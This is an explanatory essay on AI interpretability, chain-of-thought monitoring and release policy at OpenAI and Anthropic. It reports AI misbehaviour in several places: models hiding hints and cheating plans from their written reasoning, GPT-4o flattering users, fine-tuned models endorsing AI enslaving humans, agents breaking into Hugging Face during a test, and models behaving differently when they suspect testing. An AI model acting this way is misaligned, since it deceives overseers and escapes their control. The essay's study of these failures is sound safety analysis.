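Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent if judged by what activates it, but it contributes the same thing each time. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

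Several researchers think Cammarata's essay promises too much, and *Media Monitor* reports three of their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda finds it interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to and still have very little idea how millions of them together produce a plan or a lie. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

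Scale is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of their model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

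Even if every one of those neurons has a clear description, 286,000 is a lot to consider for one token. This objection is strongest against the hope of understanding everything a model does, since the circuit for one behaviour may be far smaller, as Arora and colleagues' results suggest. Nobody outside the labs knows whether results on open models also apply to unpublished ones. testingthewaters (2026) makes this point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, an otherwise friendly reply to Goodfire.

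### Which kinds of "solved" are within reach

Explaining a single output is the most achievable goal. OpenAI could not do this for GPT-4 in May 2024, because it had only descriptions of isolated neurons in an old model and features from one layer of a new one. By late 2026, researchers could explain some outputs of ordinary open models, and OpenAI's sparse circuits explain very thoroughly how small models do simple tasks.

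Nobody has a complete account of how a capable language model works. The closest anyone has come is with Cammarata's improved version of Inception v1, which only recognises images. He describes it as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. Anthropic long aimed for a full account of how models work but has moved much of its effort to more immediate uses. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

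Interpretability can already help to refute a claim that a model is safe. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and individual neurons helped to show how. Proving that no request will ever extract a nerve-agent recipe is much harder. In GPT-4's case, such knowledge could have been in the part of its activations that OpenAI's 16 million features failed to reproduce.

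## Whether it was a reason to hold back new models

In May 2024, OpenAI could not explain GPT-4 and was already training a stronger model. Thompson's case for holding new models back and Altman's case for releasing them can both be made with better arguments than the two men gave in the few sentences they exchanged.

Thompson's argument is strongest when applied to the next model. A company that has watched hundreds of millions of people use a model knows a lot about it, even if it can't explain how the model works, but it knows much less about the successor. In Digital Watch's transcript, Altman expected the next model to be "hugely better in some areas and surprisingly not as much better in others", and he didn't say which areas. If engineers knew how GPT-4 worked, they might be able to predict what a larger version would do. Otherwise they have to train it to find out, and surprises become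 more dangerous as models become more capable.

Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a good account of how they work, because experience showed which doses were safe, and Altman could have cited this precedent. A rule against releasing any model that nobody can explain would have blocked every language model so far, including small ones that did little harm. Altman reminded Thompson that in the days of GPT-3 people had doubted whether anybody could make such systems safe. His alternative to such a rule is to test a model, release it with safeguards, and correct it as problems appear.

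But a model, unlike an anaesthetic, might behave differently when it is being studied. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it.

### People and models

People trust one another without reading neurons partly because their minds are similar. They also have a lifetime's experience of how other people behave, and they can hold one another responsible. A chemist who helps somebody make a weapon knows they may go to prison. Nobody can deter a model in that way. Courts can punish the developer, but the developer's promises about a model are only as reliable as its predictions of what the model will do.

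Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since given a good reason to doubt Altman's comparison. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". He also warned that a model may not extend those principles to new situations as a person would. His example is the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which kept to a limit on manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. A person who observed that limit would usually have had scruples about the other actions too.

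In other ways a model is easier to vet than a job applicant. A developer can put it through ten thousand versions of the same temptation, each time with no memory of the others, and can keep an exact copy to examine if something goes wrong later. But a flaw in a model can do more harm than one person's bad judgement, because every copy of the model has it.

So the comparison shows that trust is possible without a neuron-level explanation, but not that it is justified for models. The comparison would be much stronger if good conduct in familiar situations predicted good conduct in strange ones about as well for models as for people. Researchers could measure this by testing models in kinds of situations that their training left out. But Pachocki says the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and he thinks it is unlikely to get one soon without help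 from more powerful AI.

### Asking a model why

Altman's reply to Thompson also relied on people's ability to explain their thinking when asked. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with its internal workings. They found that one set of features estimated the size of the answer, another determined that its last digit was 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

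The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to do addition by a separate route. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of what happened inside the model. People also misreport their reasons, as psychologists have known since the 1970s, so this result doesn't by itself show that models are less reliable than people at explaining their reasoning.

Chain of thought should be better evidence, because the model can use it to reach its answer. Anthropic tested this too, in April 2025, by putting hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by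 following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. In an OpenAI experiment published in March 2025, researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. It learned to hide the plans, and most of the cheating continued. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, by Google's count. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement.

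OpenAI had tried to avoid this problem from the start. Pachocki says the company hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly so that nobody would later feel pressure to train that reasoning to look nice. If training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to disguise how it got there.

There is still a good case for reading a model's reasoning. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak 2025) gives this as one reason why models must write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. The other is that they struggle to suppress information even when told to. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but it would find it much harder to plan a complicated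 attack without writing anything down. Anthropic's low figures may therefore be a poor guide to the cases that matter most.

Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere took a similar view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They recommended more research on the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that reading the reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the Hugging Face incident (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

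It is unclear how long this will last. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI says it did not intend this, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The Information had reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before writing the next word. This lets the model do more of its thinking in numbers that nobody can read. Pachocki and his colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Kahn reports that several critics were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

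It is therefore disputed how much recurrent depth contributed to the loss of visibility, but not that the loss occurred. Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's own evaluations showed it could rely less and less on chain of thought. He blamed this on models mixing their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and being able to do more without writing anything down. The improvement in manipulating their reasoning is a notable change because OpenAI had earlier published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

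It is harder to say whether Astra is also less honest. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that changes at OpenAI had made Astra "more prone to deception". Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could behave better on average and still be harder to check, and outsiders would then struggle more to find out which account is right.

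Researchers can test whether a model's explanations deserve trust by making predictions from them. If a model gives a reason for an answer, they can remove that reason from the question, or suppress the corresponding activations, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. The model's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would fail this test, because suppressing a step it never used would not change the answer. To support Altman's argument, a model would have to pass such tests consistently on hard tasks where it had something to gain by hiding its reasons.

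### How well OpenAI knew its models' behaviour

In Geneva, Altman called his models' behaviour "extremely well characterized". His best evidence was that hundreds of millions of people had used OpenAI's models by then, mostly without serious harm, which is far more use than any laboratory test covers.

Some arithmetic shows why size matters. Suppose a developer picks n requests at random from those that people make, and the model answers all of them safely. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of such a clean result is

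(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives no dangerous answers in n tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate of such answers is below about 3/n, the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 dangerous answers in 100 million conversations. Wide use can reveal failures this rare, but only after release, too late to help decide whether to release the next model. People who want a dangerous answer also don't pick their requests at random.

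OpenAI missed a much more common problem in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after launch. The update had done well in the company's tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Altman's defenders can fairly say that a better test would have caught this without any interpretability, and that the company corrected it quickly. Still, a company that knows its model's behaviour extremely well should have identified the flattery before release.

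In a stranger case from February 2025, outside researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

Interpretability helped here. In June 2025 OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside such models. They found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning this feature up made a model misbehave more, and turning it down reduced the misbehaviour. The researchers suggested that developers could watch for features like this during training as an early warning. But ordinary behavioural testing had already found the problem, and a modest amount of training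 on good examples largely reversed it.

The most serious case was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Altman called it the company's biggest single wake-up call in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). These failures show that Altman's May 2024 description of GPT-4 could not safely be applied to the next models, which were the ones Thompson had asked about. They don't prove that he was wrong about GPT-4 itself, since they involved later models or later training.

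A developer could answer this criticism with a record of successful forecasts. Before each release, it would publish how often it expected particular kinds of misbehaviour, including in unfamiliar settings, and an outside group would compare the forecasts with what happened. Altman's phrase would be justified if the forecasts stayed accurate as models grew stronger, but repeated surprises like July's would be strong evidence against it.

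### Interpretability as a condition of release

Most of the people who know the research best don't conclude that developers should have to understand a model before releasing it, even if its behaviour and explanations are unreliable.

Amodei came closest in tone to treating this as a reason to hold back new models. He expected that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would be very likely to find a wide range of faults, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. But he thought the full MRI was five to ten years away, so by his own estimates the systems he worried about might well arrive before it.

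Even so, Amodei opposed making such scans mandatory at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wanted export controls on chips to China. If these gave the United States a lead of a year or two, it could use part of that time to get interpretability working before building the most powerful systems. Critics can reasonably ask how unacceptable he finds the ignorance if developers may go ahead anyway. He would presumably answer that a legal requirement nobody can meet, or even define, amounts to a ban.

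Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda is less hopeful about the scan. In his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that no current approach is on track to rule out deception with high confidence. Interpretability methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. But he thinks methods that look only at behaviour have serious problems too, so he recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. That is close to the "package" Altman described in Geneva, though Nanda's essay doesn't endorse releasing models on that basis.

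Amodei describes an experiment that gives some idea of how useful the layer is. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, and four other teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The team that failed could only send the model questions, while the successful teams could also search its training data, so the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools added.

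Anthropic also used interpretability in its safety review of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. This is direct evidence that a model, unlike an anaesthetic, can act differently when it is being studied, and it would have been hard to get from behavioural testing.

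These results support holding a model back if a look inside reveals hidden misconduct, but the developer learns much less from finding nothing. To justify a stronger condition, researchers would need many more planted-flaw experiments, using frontier models and flaws designed to resist detection. All the teams would have the same access, except that only some could look inside the model. If those teams found nearly every flaw and the others missed many, regulators would have something definite to require. If they did no better, Nanda's caution would look right, and perhaps not cautious enough.

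Pachocki wants companies to scale up only as fast as confidence in alignment and monitoring allows, under safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies can enforce. He doesn't require a full explanation of the model, and thinks no description that people can fully understand would capture how these systems work overall. By September 2026 he believed that no lab had solved alignment or monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped to strengthen monitoring by combining chain of thought with signals from inside the network, which would involve interpretability.

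Pachocki also says the strongest argument for carrying on is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Kahn (2026) calls this reasoning circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. It is less circular if other developers won't stop, because an attacker's model is a danger whether or not OpenAI builds its own. The argument is much weaker if they would stop, and Pachocki says it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

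### Altman and the slowdown

In June 2026 Altman still opposed making companies get approval before releasing a model. He wanted Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026). But that month he and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development at all the companies "when needed", as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

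Competition gives AI labs a reason to slow down together. By late July many AI leaders thought that progress might soon require a slowdown but that no lab could slow down alone without falling behind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI paused some of its work on models. Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, with reasoning that was harder to monitor. The pause had given OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards, but it released the model despite the remaining uncertainty.

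Altman backed Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" on 12 September. Two days later he wrote that older safety policies dealt mainly with the release of finished models and neglected what happens while a company develops them. OpenAI would now write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly. It would not wait for Congress or an antitrust exemption, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*. Altman accepted that the shift would have drawbacks but thought it worth making to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

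Altman's new position improves on Thompson's question by covering training as well as release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did it during a test, so a rule that covered only releases would not have stopped them. His position also shifts the burden of proof. In Geneva he treated the lack of an explanation as no reason to stop, but he has now told Fortune that OpenAI should neither train nor deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it and that it follows human intent. This doesn't require anyone to solve interpretability, but the case will be harder to make for a company that can't explain its model and is becoming less able to follow its reasoning.

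How much the promise restrains OpenAI depends on what counts as credible. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The most convincing evidence of restraint would be OpenAI declining to train or release a valuable model because it could not make the safety case, and giving reasons that outsiders could check.

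On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further by proposing limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might need such limits, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Thompson had suggested something similar in Geneva, but was asking about the next release, while Altman applies the idea to superintelligence.

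The same day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. In the passage Reece quotes, one purpose of the wait is to give human researchers more time to study the new model. Amodei admits that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 or more he would like.
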